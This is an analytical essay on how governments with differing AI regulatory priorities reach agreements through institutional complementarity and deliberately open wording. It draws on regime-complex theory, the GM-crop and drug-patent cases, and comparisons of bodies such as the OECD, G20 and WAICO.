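# Institutional complementarity and productive ambiguity in agreements on AI regulation

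## Why regions want different AI rules, and what an agreement between them can be

Governments that disagree about how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) can still reach agreements through institutional complementarity and productive ambiguity. Institutional complementarity means that one institution makes another more effective. Productive ambiguity, which diplomats usually call constructive ambiguity, is deliberately open wording that lets parties agree when they could not agree on exact wording. Both ideas are older than AI regulation, but they matter to it because governments endorse much the same principles and then write different laws.

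The principles do look alike. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, introduced a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 that applies to all 194 of its member states. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has its own AI principles. According to K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a British research briefing, the two lists overlap on human rights and inclusion. The latest common text is *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which G20 ministers endorsed in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. The G20 is a forum of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the European Union. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). In a companion statement, *AI Prosperity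 Objectives* (2026), the ministers acknowledged the group's earlier AI principles and recognised "human-centric" approaches to AI.

European legislators also use "human-centric" for the AI they want, and they back the term with binding duties and fines. Three months before Chapel Hill, the American president rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in the opening section of an order he signed. Ministers from both sides could still endorse the same two texts.

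### What each region puts first

Regions want different AI rules partly because some build the technology and others mostly use it. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Governments whose companies sell AI have reason to fear rules that slow those companies down, while protection and access matter more to governments whose citizens mostly use other countries' systems. Industry does not fully explain the difference, though, since the United States and China regulate in nearly opposite ways.

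The European Union puts the protection of rights first, within a single market. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, aims at "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights" while supporting innovation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amends the Act and postpones much of it. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI for employment, education or credit assessment, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review explains. Duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They also prohibited, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

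The United States government puts commercial freedom and national advantage first. A December 2025 order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ties American leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains". The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers of the most capable models give the government up to 30 days of access before release. On 29 September, the White House issued *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), together with an accord with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's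 preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Not all states share this preference, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that more and more of them were regulating AI despite the president's warning.

China's government puts state control first at home. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require that output follow the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of civic ideals, and not disrupt economic or social order. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) reports that providers must also monitor content in real time. Abroad, Chinese officials emphasise access to AI. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the state planning commission released an action plan covering shared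 computing, open ecosystems and security governance. Officials presented the organisation as a way to narrow the "intelligence gap" between countries. No Western country signed the agreement, and experts at a dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the organisation was more for show than a source of clear commitments.

India's government starts from inclusion. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published just before India hosted a global AI summit. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety "is closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and he listed fair access to computing power and data among the essentials. European officials would find this language familiar, but the European law is mainly about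 what AI systems may do to people, whereas Vaishnaw was at least as concerned with who has access to them.

The African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, also put development first, and neither has a binding AI law. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 adopted a declaration on AI that proposed a 60-billion-dollar fund for the continent. ASEAN's ministers extended their voluntary guide on AI ethics to generative AI in January 2025. The priority makes sense because many of these populations use little AI. Bengio and colleagues put adoption at probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half the population in some countries. Organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group that ranked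 capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety.

### Regimes, soft law and precision

In international relations, a regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures on which states' expectations converge in one area. Governments that share the OECD's definition of AI, its principles and its classification of AI incidents have the beginnings of a regime, because each knows roughly what the others will count as an AI system or an incident.

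AI is governed by a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue, with none ranked above the others. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, for example, leaders of the G7 rich democracies discussed AI in Évian, all 193 UN members met in Geneva, the UN's telecommunications agency held its own AI summit, and China prepared its new organisation in Shanghai. A government that dislikes its prospects in one of these bodies can take the issue to another, which scholars call forum shopping.

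Agreements also differ in how firmly they commit the parties. Soft law consists of commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations and principles. The Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, is soft law, and the EU joined it in June 2026 without repealing any laws. Binding law creates legal obligations. A company that breaks the AI Act, for example, can be fined. K4DD gives the usual argument for soft law, which is that governments can adopt it faster and more of them take part because breaking it carries no built-in penalty. For the same reason, a long list of signatories is weak evidence that any of them intend to act on the agreement.

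Precision is the degree to which a rule states exactly what it requires, permits or forbids. The EU's start date of 2 December 2027 is more precise than a promise to act "where appropriate". Whether a rule is precise is a separate question from whether it is binding. The American framework specifies a number of days, but companies may decline to join. The new European prohibition on intimate images is binding, but for systems not built for that purpose it depends on whether the provider had "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which an authority or a court will have to decide for each system.

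Even the AI Act's central category, high-risk AI, has unclear boundaries. In an early study that Al-Maamari cites, the appliedAI Institute for Europe reviewed more than 100 AI systems and classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk. It could not determine whether the remaining 40 per cent were high-risk. In 2026, legislators rewrote the definition of a "safety component", one of the terms that decide whether a system is high-risk, because providers could not tell from the old wording whether it covered their products. The new definition excludes AI that serves only convenience or user assistance.

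### Four ways to agree despite disagreement

Two governments that cannot settle what AI rules are for have roughly four ways to join one arrangement anyway.

Regions can give different tasks to different bodies. The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's scientific panel, whose remit also includes human rights, culture and the economy. The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence, and left that work to the governments in the Global Dialogue. So far this is only a division of labour, in which overlapping institutions handle different tasks or parts of an issue. It becomes institutional complementarity if the report makes the panel's work more useful, or the panel makes the dialogue's decisions better.

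Governments can choose words that each side reads in its own way. In the Carolina Principles, ministers undertake to apply existing sector-specific rules to new technologies "where appropriate" and to focus any new regulation on matters that existing law cannot adequately address. An American official can read this as advice against anything like the AI Act. A European official can answer that the Act exists because older law did not cover AI, and that the ministers also called for preserving "national sovereignty". The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) follows the American reading and reports that the document calls on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the Principles contain no sentence about such bodies. This kind of productive ambiguity does not depend on secrecy, since both delegations may know that they disagree and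 still prefer an ambiguous agreement to none. Whether governments also mean measurably different things by words such as "safety" is a separate empirical question.

The parties to an agreement can fix a goal and leave the means to each party. The G20 ministers did this on a small scale when they favoured outcome-based standards that let regulators' goals "be met through different technical approaches". A treaty can do it with a choice-of-means clause, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does. Such a clause states the parties' differences openly instead of hiding them in the wording, so each party can see that the other will use a law where it uses guidance, or an agency where it uses courts. The goal then has to be definite enough that someone could tell when a party has missed it.

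Parties can also make a dual-purpose commitment, in which they agree to one action for different purposes. The Carolina Principles give two justifications for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. One clause says that sandboxes reduce "unnecessary barriers" to research, and another says that their data help governments revise or develop regulation. A government that wants fewer rules and one that wants better-informed rules can therefore both set up a sandbox without either having to persuade the other. This differs from ambiguity because the parties mean the same thing by "sandbox".

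One document can use several of these at once, as the Carolina Principles do, but they are worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways. An ambiguous phrase causes trouble when an official has to apply it to a particular company. A dual-purpose commitment can last for years and then collapse when the agreed action stops serving one side, even though nobody has disputed the wording. When the parties have divided the work among several institutions, the more likely problem is that two of them start doing the same job, or that some of the work is left to none of them.

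### What would count as success

It is harder to tell whether such agreements change what governments do. A government may sign a text that describes what it already meant to do, so neither its signature nor its compliance shows that the agreement had an effect. The United States hosted the Chapel Hill meeting, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told reporters that the American message to the guests had been "more growth and innovation". If Washington goes on preferring light regulation, that will not be evidence that the Carolina Principles influenced it.

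The EU joined a consensus in favour of flexible rules in September 2026, but this does not seem to explain why it postponed its own high-risk duties by 16 months. Parliament and Council adopted the delay on 8 July, eight weeks before the ministers met, and the reasons they gave were unfinished standards and the burden on companies.

Stronger evidence would come from a government that signs up to something it was not already doing and then changes a law, a budget or an agency's practice in that direction, while similar governments that did not sign make no such change. Few AI agreements have existed long enough to produce such a case. The G20's leaders, for example, were due to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption only in December 2026. Treaties on trade, the environment and arms have longer records, and experiments can isolate the effect of wording, which diplomatic history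 cannot.

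## How overlapping institutions come to divide the work

Economists and sociologists developed the idea of institutional complementarity to explain differences between national economies. They wanted to know whether a country's banks, labour markets and company law work better in some combinations than in others. Several of them met in Paris in September 2003 to discuss the question, but they did not agree on what complementarity was. *Dialogue on 'Institutional complementarity and political economy'* (Crouch, Streeck and colleagues, 2005) contains excerpts from the papers they wrote for the meeting.

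Colin Crouch, a sociologist, found three meanings of "complementarity" in use. In the strictest, two institutions make up for each other's deficiencies. For example, American workers change jobs easily, but company pensions that they cannot take with them give them a reason to stay. The second comes from economics, where two goods are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. In Crouch's example, cheaper flour makes pizza cheaper, so people buy more tomatoes. Only the pizza connects the two ingredients, and a change in taste could end the connection. In the third, institutions are complementary when they are similar, as when a country relies on markets for both finance and employment. Crouch thought this use misleading, because similar institutions tend to share the same weaknesses. By the same reasoning, two international bodies are not complementary just because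 they have the same mandate and methods.

Peter Hall, a political scientist in the group, used the term for cases where one institution enhances the effects of another. Economists have a formal test for this. Let V stand for what an arrangement achieves by some agreed yardstick, and compare four situations: both institutions exist, only A exists, only B exists, or neither does. A and B are complementary if

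V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither) > 0

Suppose that institution A alone scores 3, B alone scores 2, both together score 7, and having neither scores 0. Combining them then brings a gain of 7 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 2 beyond what they achieve separately. Adding A raises the score by 3 without B and by 5 with B. The formula adds back the score with neither institution because subtracting the two separate scores removes that baseline twice. If national laws already achieve 1 without either institution, the four scores become 8, 4, 3 and 1, and the gain is still 2.

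A result of zero means that the two contributions simply add up, so the institutions divide the labour without complementing each other. A negative result means that they duplicate or interfere with each other's work.

The test is hard to apply, because nobody can observe all four situations for the same pair of institutions. Robert Boyer, an economist at the meeting, noted that people recognise complementarity only after the event. The answer also depends on how benefit is judged, which is why Hall asked what effects a researcher had in mind and whom they benefited. He cited an argument that concentrated share ownership and entrenched employee power complement each other from the shareholders' point of view, even if the combination does nothing for workers or for growth.

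Bruno Amable, another economist in the group, defined compatibility, a weaker relation than complementarity. Two institutions are compatible if their coexistence does not lead any political force to try to keep one and change the other. It is much easier to show that two international bodies have stopped conflicting than to show that each makes the other work better.

### Nested games

The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck wanted any theory of complementarity to explain how it could arise without a designer. In post-war Japan, lifetime employment, a restricted labour market and close ties between firms and their main banks worked well together, but nobody had planned them as a set. Employers short of workers had stopped hiring from one another early in the twentieth century. Unions won lifetime employment after the war. The banking system grew out of the government's development policy, and firms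 only later found that it helped them keep their promises to staff in bad years.

No world government assigns tasks to international organisations. In 2014 the political scientists Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude set out a theory of how overlapping organisations could still come to divide the work. *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes* (Henning and Pratt, 2021) cites it for the finding that a division of labour can reduce both inconsistent rules and forum shopping.

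The theory begins with states that belong to several overlapping institutions. Political scientists say that a government in both a trade organisation and an environmental treaty is playing nested games, because its best move in one depends on what happens in the other. A victory in the trade organisation may not be worth having if it puts the government in breach of the treaty.

Contradictory rules therefore harm such a government. Oberthür and Gehring (2006), in *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*, gave two reasons. A state with incompatible obligations has to break one of them, which damages its reputation for keeping promises. Breaking an obligation also endangers the benefits the state hoped to gain from cooperation, which depend on other states expecting compliance. So the government checks each new rule against its commitments elsewhere, even if it would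 like one of the bodies to have final authority.

Governments still disagree about which body should take the lead. Oberthür and Gehring compared the situation to the Battle of the Sexes, a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. For example, exporting countries might gain 3 and importing countries 2 if everyone follows the trade body, while importing countries gain 3 and exporting countries 2 if everyone follows the environmental body. If the two bodies issue contradictory rules, nobody gains anything. Each side would therefore rather accept the other's preferred body than have contradictory rules. Once they have settled on one arrangement, neither side gains by departing from it alone, so the body that regulates first has an advantage.

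Negotiators in two overlapping institutions adapt each institution's rules to the other's, and later negotiators take each adjustment as given. After enough rounds, the institutions handle different parts of the issue, although nobody planned this division.

How two institutions divide the work depends on the balance of power between their supporters. If one body's supporters are much stronger, they can keep the issue for that body or draw a boundary that leaves the other with whatever they do not want. If the two camps are about equally strong, neither can shut the other out, and a clean separation would require each to give up its say over cases it cares about. Gehring and Faude therefore expected balanced power to produce permanent shared governance, in which both bodies' rules apply to the same decisions and settle different aspects of them. They examined two disputes in which the members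 of both bodies disagreed sharply about who should gain.

### Trade in genetically modified crops

The World Trade Organization (WTO) regulated first, through its 1994 agreement on health measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers import restrictions that protect human, animal or plant health. Countries had previously been free to restrict genetically modified (GM) products as long as they treated foreign and domestic ones alike. Under the SPS Agreement, they need sufficient scientific evidence and a risk assessment. A country without sufficient evidence may still restrict a product as a precaution, but it must base the restriction on the available information, seek more, and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

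In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, began negotiating a separate protocol on the safety of GM organisms. The Miami Group of exporters (the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay) wanted few limits on trade. The EU and many developing countries wanted importing countries to have more freedom to refuse GM imports. EU environment ministers became more determined after the union lost a WTO dispute over hormone-treated beef in 1998. The talks broke down early in 1999, and Canada, Japan and the United States then made proposals for regulating biotechnology at the WTO, whose ministers were about to meet in Seattle. Developing countries objected that the biodiversity negotiations were the better forum.

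Oberthür and Gehring treat that refusal as evidence of the seemingly weaker body's strength, since governments that had promised to write rules in one institution were unwilling to write them in another. But the Seattle conference collapsed without launching any negotiations, so the proposals would probably have failed anyway.

Earlier WTO rules visibly shaped the Cartagena Protocol, which was adopted in January 2000. An exporter of GM seed needs the importing country's agreement in advance, but that country must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment. The criteria for the assessment are more detailed than those in the SPS Agreement and do not obviously diverge from them. GM organisms meant for direct use as food or feed, or for processing, make up about 90 per cent of the trade and are generally exempt from the advance procedure. The Protocol gives importers more room for precaution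 than the SPS Agreement does. A country may act despite scientific uncertainty, with no duty to gather more information or to review its decision within a reasonable time. It may also weigh social and economic effects if this is consistent with its other international obligations.

The negotiators also had to decide which treaty would prevail if the two conflicted. The Miami Group feared that the Protocol, as the later treaty, would override WTO law, and it proposed a clause placing the Protocol below earlier agreements. The EU opposed this and would have accepted leaving the matter out. In the final preamble, the parties recognise that trade and environment "should be mutually supportive", state that the Protocol "shall not be interpreted as implying a change in" existing rights and obligations, and add that this is "not intended to subordinate" the Protocol to other agreements. Exporting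 countries can quote the passage on existing rights, and importing countries the one on subordination. The division of labour between the two bodies thus rested partly on productive ambiguity.

The result fits the theory fairly well. WTO law limits import restrictions, while the Protocol sets out how to assess GM organisms and offers help to countries that lack the capacity to do so. A decision to refuse a shipment of GM seed falls under both treaties, as one would expect where two strong camps oppose each other.

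But the terms were unequal. Oberthür and Gehring concluded that the Protocol's supporters could take over part of the WTO's field only by accepting its basic approach. The Protocol comes close to capping the protection that an importing country can justify, which is unusual in an environmental agreement. Zelli, Gupta and van Asselt, in *Institutional Interactions at the Crossroads*, see the case as part of the dominance of liberal environmentalism, the view that environmental protection should be compatible with free markets. They add that states and others constantly challenge this dominance inside regime complexes. On either reading, one side's principles can set the limits for the other in a stable division of labour.

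A dispute tested the arrangement in 2003, when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about the EU's delays in approving GM products. Oberthür and Gehring, writing while the case was pending, thought that the WTO's dispute bodies had good reason to avoid an open conflict with the Protocol. In September 2006 the WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that bans in several of its member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel held that it did not have to take the Protocol into account, because none of the three complainants was a party to it. The ruling left the EU's approval system in place, which avoided an open conflict, but the Protocol's conciliatory preamble did not help the EU against countries that had stayed outside the Protocol.

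This history is better evidence of compatibility than of complementarity. Oberthür and Gehring classed the influence of each body on the other as disruptive, because each reduced what the other could regulate. Passing the formal test would require evidence that the WTO protects trade better because the Protocol exists, or that the Protocol protects biodiversity better because of the WTO. Such a gain would most plausibly come from the help for developing countries, because a government with trained risk assessors can protect its environment and produce the scientific evidence that WTO law requires.

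### Drug patents and public health

The TRIPS Agreement, which came into force with the WTO in 1995, requires members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years, including on medicines. It came about partly through forum shopping. The United States, European governments and Japan had failed to get stronger patent rules through the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries could block them, so they moved the issue into trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in return.

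By the late 1990s HIV drugs cost more than 10,000 dollars a year per patient, and health ministries in poor countries wanted to know what the new patent rules allowed. TRIPS permits governments to issue compulsory licences, which let another company make a patented product without the owner's consent in return for payment. Governments and drug companies disagreed about when a country could use one. In 1998 about 40 companies sued the South African government over a law intended to make medicines cheaper, but they dropped the case in 2001. In 1999, while the case was under way, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) instructed its staff to help governments analyse what trade agreements meant for public health.

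Most of these governments belonged to both organisations. The developing countries among them, led by the African members, took the health argument to the WTO rather than trying to write rival patent rules at the WHO. In Doha in November 2001, ministers declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health. They confirmed that each member could choose its grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counted as a national emergency. Some legislatures later used these freedoms much more fully than others.

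The Doha Declaration did not solve a problem facing countries without drug factories. They had nobody to license at home, and because a compulsory licence had to serve mainly the domestic market of the country that issued it, foreign manufacturers could not use one to make a patented drug mainly for export to them. Ministers asked the WTO's TRIPS council to find a solution by the end of 2002. The United States wanted to limit the diseases covered, and that December it blocked a draft that the other members were ready to accept.

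On 30 August 2003 the members agreed to waive the domestic-market rule under certain conditions. The importing country notifies the council of the drug and the quantity it needs. An exporting country then licenses a company to make only that quantity, and the company marks the product so that traders cannot easily divert it to richer markets. Members agreed in 2005 to write the waiver into the treaty, and the amendment took effect in 2017.

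In the resulting division of labour, the WTO's members kept control of patent law, and most of the medical work stayed with the WHO. WHO staff maintain a list of essential medicines, advise ministries on using the TRIPS exceptions and, since 2001, have checked the quality of generic drugs for international buyers. This case fits the idea of complementarity better than the crop dispute does, because the right to import a generic drug is more useful to a government if competent people have already checked the drug, and the check is more useful if the government may legally import the drug.

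In the waiver's first ten years, though, only one country, Rwanda, used it to import drugs, an HIV medicine from a Canadian manufacturer. Defenders of the system argue that the possibility of a licence is enough to lower prices. That may be true, but the effect is hard to separate from the other reasons HIV drugs became cheaper.

The settlement also failed to end forum shopping. American negotiators later wrote narrower grounds for compulsory licences into bilateral trade agreements, including one with Singapore in 2003. The United States belonged to both bodies and had accepted one balance among nearly 150 WTO members, but it sought a different one in talks with a single smaller country.

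### Forum shopping and instrumental conflict

Early research on regime complexes treated this sort of behaviour as the normal result of overlap. As Henning and Pratt describe that work, each institution makes its own decisions, no hierarchy resolves contradictions, and states take advantage of both facts. A state can shop for a friendly forum, or it can pursue strategic inconsistency by deliberately creating a rule in one body that contradicts a rule in another. Both tactics suit governments with enough staff and market power to operate in several bodies at once.

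In development finance, China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which overlaps with the World Bank. According to *Complex cooptation* (2025), the new bank gives China a real chance to shop between forums, which threatens the bargain that had tied it to the World Bank. Faude and Parizek, who compare this case with the crop dispute, are less pessimistic. They accept that states lose joint gains in the short run when a group uses one institution to contest another, but argue that in the longer run a costly rival institution can convince the defenders of the old one that the challengers are serious. The defenders may then offer a better deal.

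Henning and Pratt try to explain why some regime complexes encourage forum shopping and others do not. They drop the usual requirement that no institution ranks above the others, so that they can compare complexes by hierarchy, the extent to which some institutions accept the authority of others, and by differentiation, the extent to which institutions do different things. A complex low on both is fragmented, and a complex high on both is integrated. They expect governments to change their policies more as either dimension rises, because governments then have fewer contradictory rules to exploit and fewer alternatives to a forum they dislike. AI governance would be near the fragmented end, since the research that *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) builds on found that AI governance institutions are non-hierarchical and only weakly differentiated by function.

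In these terms, Gehring and Faude's theory describes how differentiation can grow without hierarchy. Henning and Pratt add that the process can also reverse. When dissatisfied states create a competing institution, authority becomes less hierarchical, and the next dissatisfied state has another institution to turn to.

The motives behind a conflict may matter as much as the structure. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn, 2025, *European Journal of International Relations*) examines 77 conflicts in which actors disputed which of two institutions' norms or rules should prevail, and distinguishes them by how they begin. A non-instrumental conflict is a side effect of specialisation, in which two institutions' rules call for incompatible responses to a new event. Because nobody involved necessarily wants to weaken the other institution, the parties are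 likely to cooperate on a solution, and the institutions become better integrated. In an instrumental conflict, someone deliberately sets one rule against another for political advantage, which makes cooperation less likely and fragmentation more likely. A statistical grouping of the 77 conflicts produced benign, malign and hybrid clusters, and the study followed cases from each over time.

This kind of clustering shows which features of conflicts tend to occur together, but it cannot by itself show that motive caused the outcome, so the case studies matter. The crop dispute does not fit neatly on either side. Both camps pressed for the forum whose rules suited them, which looks instrumental, but they reached a settlement that most of them could accept. Faude and Fuss, in *Coordination or conflict?*, similarly question the assumption that states which create overlap on purpose almost always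 end up in conflict. Hofmann, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing organizational (dis)entanglements*, argue that writers who ignore the links between international organisations are biased towards predicting doom.

### When complementarity should fail

Gehring and Faude's mechanism depends on states that belong to both institutions and would suffer if their rules conflicted, so it should fail where there are few such states. If two rival groups of countries each have their own institution, the rules can conflict without any country having to break its commitments. The WTO panel's treatment of the Cartagena Protocol is a mild example, since the complainants had no obligations under the Protocol to reconcile with their trade claims.

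A division of work should also fail to emerge where commitments are too weak for contradictions between them to cause problems, since a government can sign two incompatible declarations and act on neither. Soft law can still support a division of work, however. In the 1980s and 1990s, ministers at a series of North Sea conferences agreed on non-binding pollution targets. Largely the same countries were parties to the binding treaty on the north-east Atlantic, and they then adopted such targets as law without much difficulty. Oberthür and Gehring note that a transfer like this is useful only when the receiving institution has some means of enforcement that the first one lacks. The treaty made binding what the conferences had agreed, which comes close to complementarity in the strict sense.

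A third obstacle is a powerful state that does better when the rules clash. In the earlier example, neither side gained anything from contradictory rules. Suppose instead that exporting countries gain 4 from a contradiction, because their companies can then follow whichever rule they prefer. Their favourite settlement would give them only 3, so they have no reason to accept any boundary. The forum-shopping literature describes this situation, which is most likely where a government mainly wants to avoid being regulated.

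Bodies that do the same job with the same tools have little to add to each other, even if their members get along. Informal institutions often avoid this problem by taking on work that treaty bodies do badly. In an example from E-International Relations, countries worried about weapons proliferation created the Australia Group, an informal arrangement in which national experts work together on technical matters. It supports the binding treaties on chemical and biological weapons without competing with them for authority.

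When power is lopsided, institutions can divide the work in an orderly way that achieves little for the weaker side, whose members may then leave to build their own institution. How much damage this does depends on who leaves. Rabitz (2016), in *Regime Complexes, Critical Actors and Institutional Layering*, describes critical actors, which other states cannot effectively exclude from cooperation because, for example, they contribute so much to a public good. States that need such an actor have less freedom to move an issue to a forum it rejects. The EU and its allies could conclude a biosafety protocol without the United States, but they could not stop American exporters from challenging import restrictions through the WTO.

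## Whether the bodies that govern AI complement one another

Researchers have found it easier to count and classify the institutions that govern AI than to measure whether one makes another more effective. Johannes Geith and colleagues drew the first systematic map in 2025 by coding more than a hundred institutions. They found that the institutions cluster in Europe and differ little in function. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes new and partly overlapping arrangements.

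Weak differentiation among institutions makes complementarity unlikely to be the general rule in AI governance. Complementarity may still hold for particular pairs, because labels for what institutions do are coarse. Two bodies that both write standards would get the same label even if one wrote tests for medical software and the other for cars, and the label would not indicate whether either uses the other's work.

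Geith's team stopped collecting before the newest bodies appeared. A study from June 2026, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, covers several of them, including the organisation in its title, which China's premier had proposed the year before. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared 15 institutions and texts from four groups: Western-led bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies of the Global South and Chinese-led initiatives. They coded from public documents how each one admits members, how much organisational machinery it has, and how strongly it emphasises seven families of principles. Each family received 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the families into an index:

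orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scores −2, the G7's Hiroshima Process −1.5, the OECD principles −1, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, the African Union's strategy +1.5 and WAICO +2. The index adds three families and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, and a body at 0 leans slightly towards rights and safety. The order of the scores is therefore more informative than whether they are positive or negative.

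The researchers also scored each text from 0 to 2 on its concern with closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Of the eight texts led by Western countries and their partners, six score 0 and two score 1. Of the other seven, six score 2 and ASEAN's guide scores 1. This could be the start of a division of labour, in which some bodies write rules on safety and rights while others give poorer countries the means to use and regulate AI. However, the bodies that screen members for shared values are also the ones that stress rights and safety, so the two kinds of work fall largely to different groups of countries.

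### WAICO since its founding

The June study gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for machinery, with one point available for each of a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. That score is already out of date. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including 12 from Asia and 10 from Africa. Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August the total had reached 38.

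Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes WAICO's terms. Any state may join, and each has one vote in the council, which is supposed to decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation may deal only with civilian uses of AI. With a charter, voting rules and a defined membership, WAICO would now score at least 3 on the June study's scale. Sytnik points out that most states help discuss AI rules, while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. She asks whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numbers into technological strength or mainly extend China's influence.

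WAICO's aims are broad enough to overlap with those of almost every other body. Its agreement commits members to "a people-centered approach" and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports the most distinctive offer so far, Xi Jinping's pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. At 1,000 places a year for all developing countries, the programme is small, but it is the part of WAICO's work most likely to complement other bodies, because a trained official could use the OECD's definitions or an international standard better than an untrained one. This will depend on what the courses teach, and there are no results yet.

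### Who belongs to which body

Gehring and Faude expected two overlapping institutions to divide the work when many states belong to both and would suffer if their rules clashed. The table applies that condition to five governments and unions. The EU and the African Union are not states, so they take part in some bodies on special terms.

| Body | United States | China | European Union | India | African Union |
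|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | member | partner, not a member | takes part without a vote | partner, not a member | no |
| G7 | member | no | takes part | sometimes a guest | sometimes a guest |
| G20 | member | member | member | member | member |
| APEC (Pacific Rim economies) | member | member | no | no | no |
| WAICO | no | founding member | no | no | no, but some of its states are members |
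| UN Global Dialogue | may attend as a UN member | may attend as a UN member | UN observer | may attend as a UN member | UN observer |

The United States and China both belong to the G20 and APEC, and both have a seat at the Global Dialogue. They are also full members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has 175 members. China does not belong to the OECD or the G7, and the United States does not belong to WAICO.

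Western bodies that govern AI complement one another easily. Every G7 country belongs to the OECD and the EU takes part in both, so a contradiction between the two would embarrass the same governments. These governments have also combined some of the work. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed and 15 founding members launched in 2020, merged with the OECD's AI programme in 2024.

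WAICO shares far fewer members with the Western bodies. Brazil and Serbia signed the WAICO agreement and also belong to the Global Partnership, whose members commit to human rights and democratic values. Brazil and Indonesia, another founder of WAICO, are candidates for OECD membership, so the OECD invites both to meetings of all its substantive committees that are open to every member. If WAICO adopted a definition of an AI incident that contradicted the OECD's, Brazilian officials would have to deal with the clash, which gives them a reason to prevent it. But Brazil, Serbia and Indonesia are not what Rabitz calls critical actors, because they do not supply much of the world's AI and neither the United States nor China needs their consent to write rules.

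India could have been a stronger link between these bodies if it had joined WAICO. It belongs to the Global Partnership, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, many of whose members joined WAICO. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) argued that staying out could isolate India in debates on AI norms.

### Robustness, from principle to standard

Membership shows where complementarity is possible, and following a single commitment from one body to the next can show whether it occurs. Robustness is a good example because nobody objects to it. Under the OECD principles, adopted in 2019, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety risks. For example, a program that reads X-rays should still work on images from an older scanner. A few weeks later, G20 governments,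 including China's, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text. Neither group explained how to test for robustness, how much error is acceptable, or who should answer for a failure.

The G7 filled part of this gap. Its Hiroshima Process, begun under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code asks them to test their systems before and after release and to reduce the risks they find. The tests can include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

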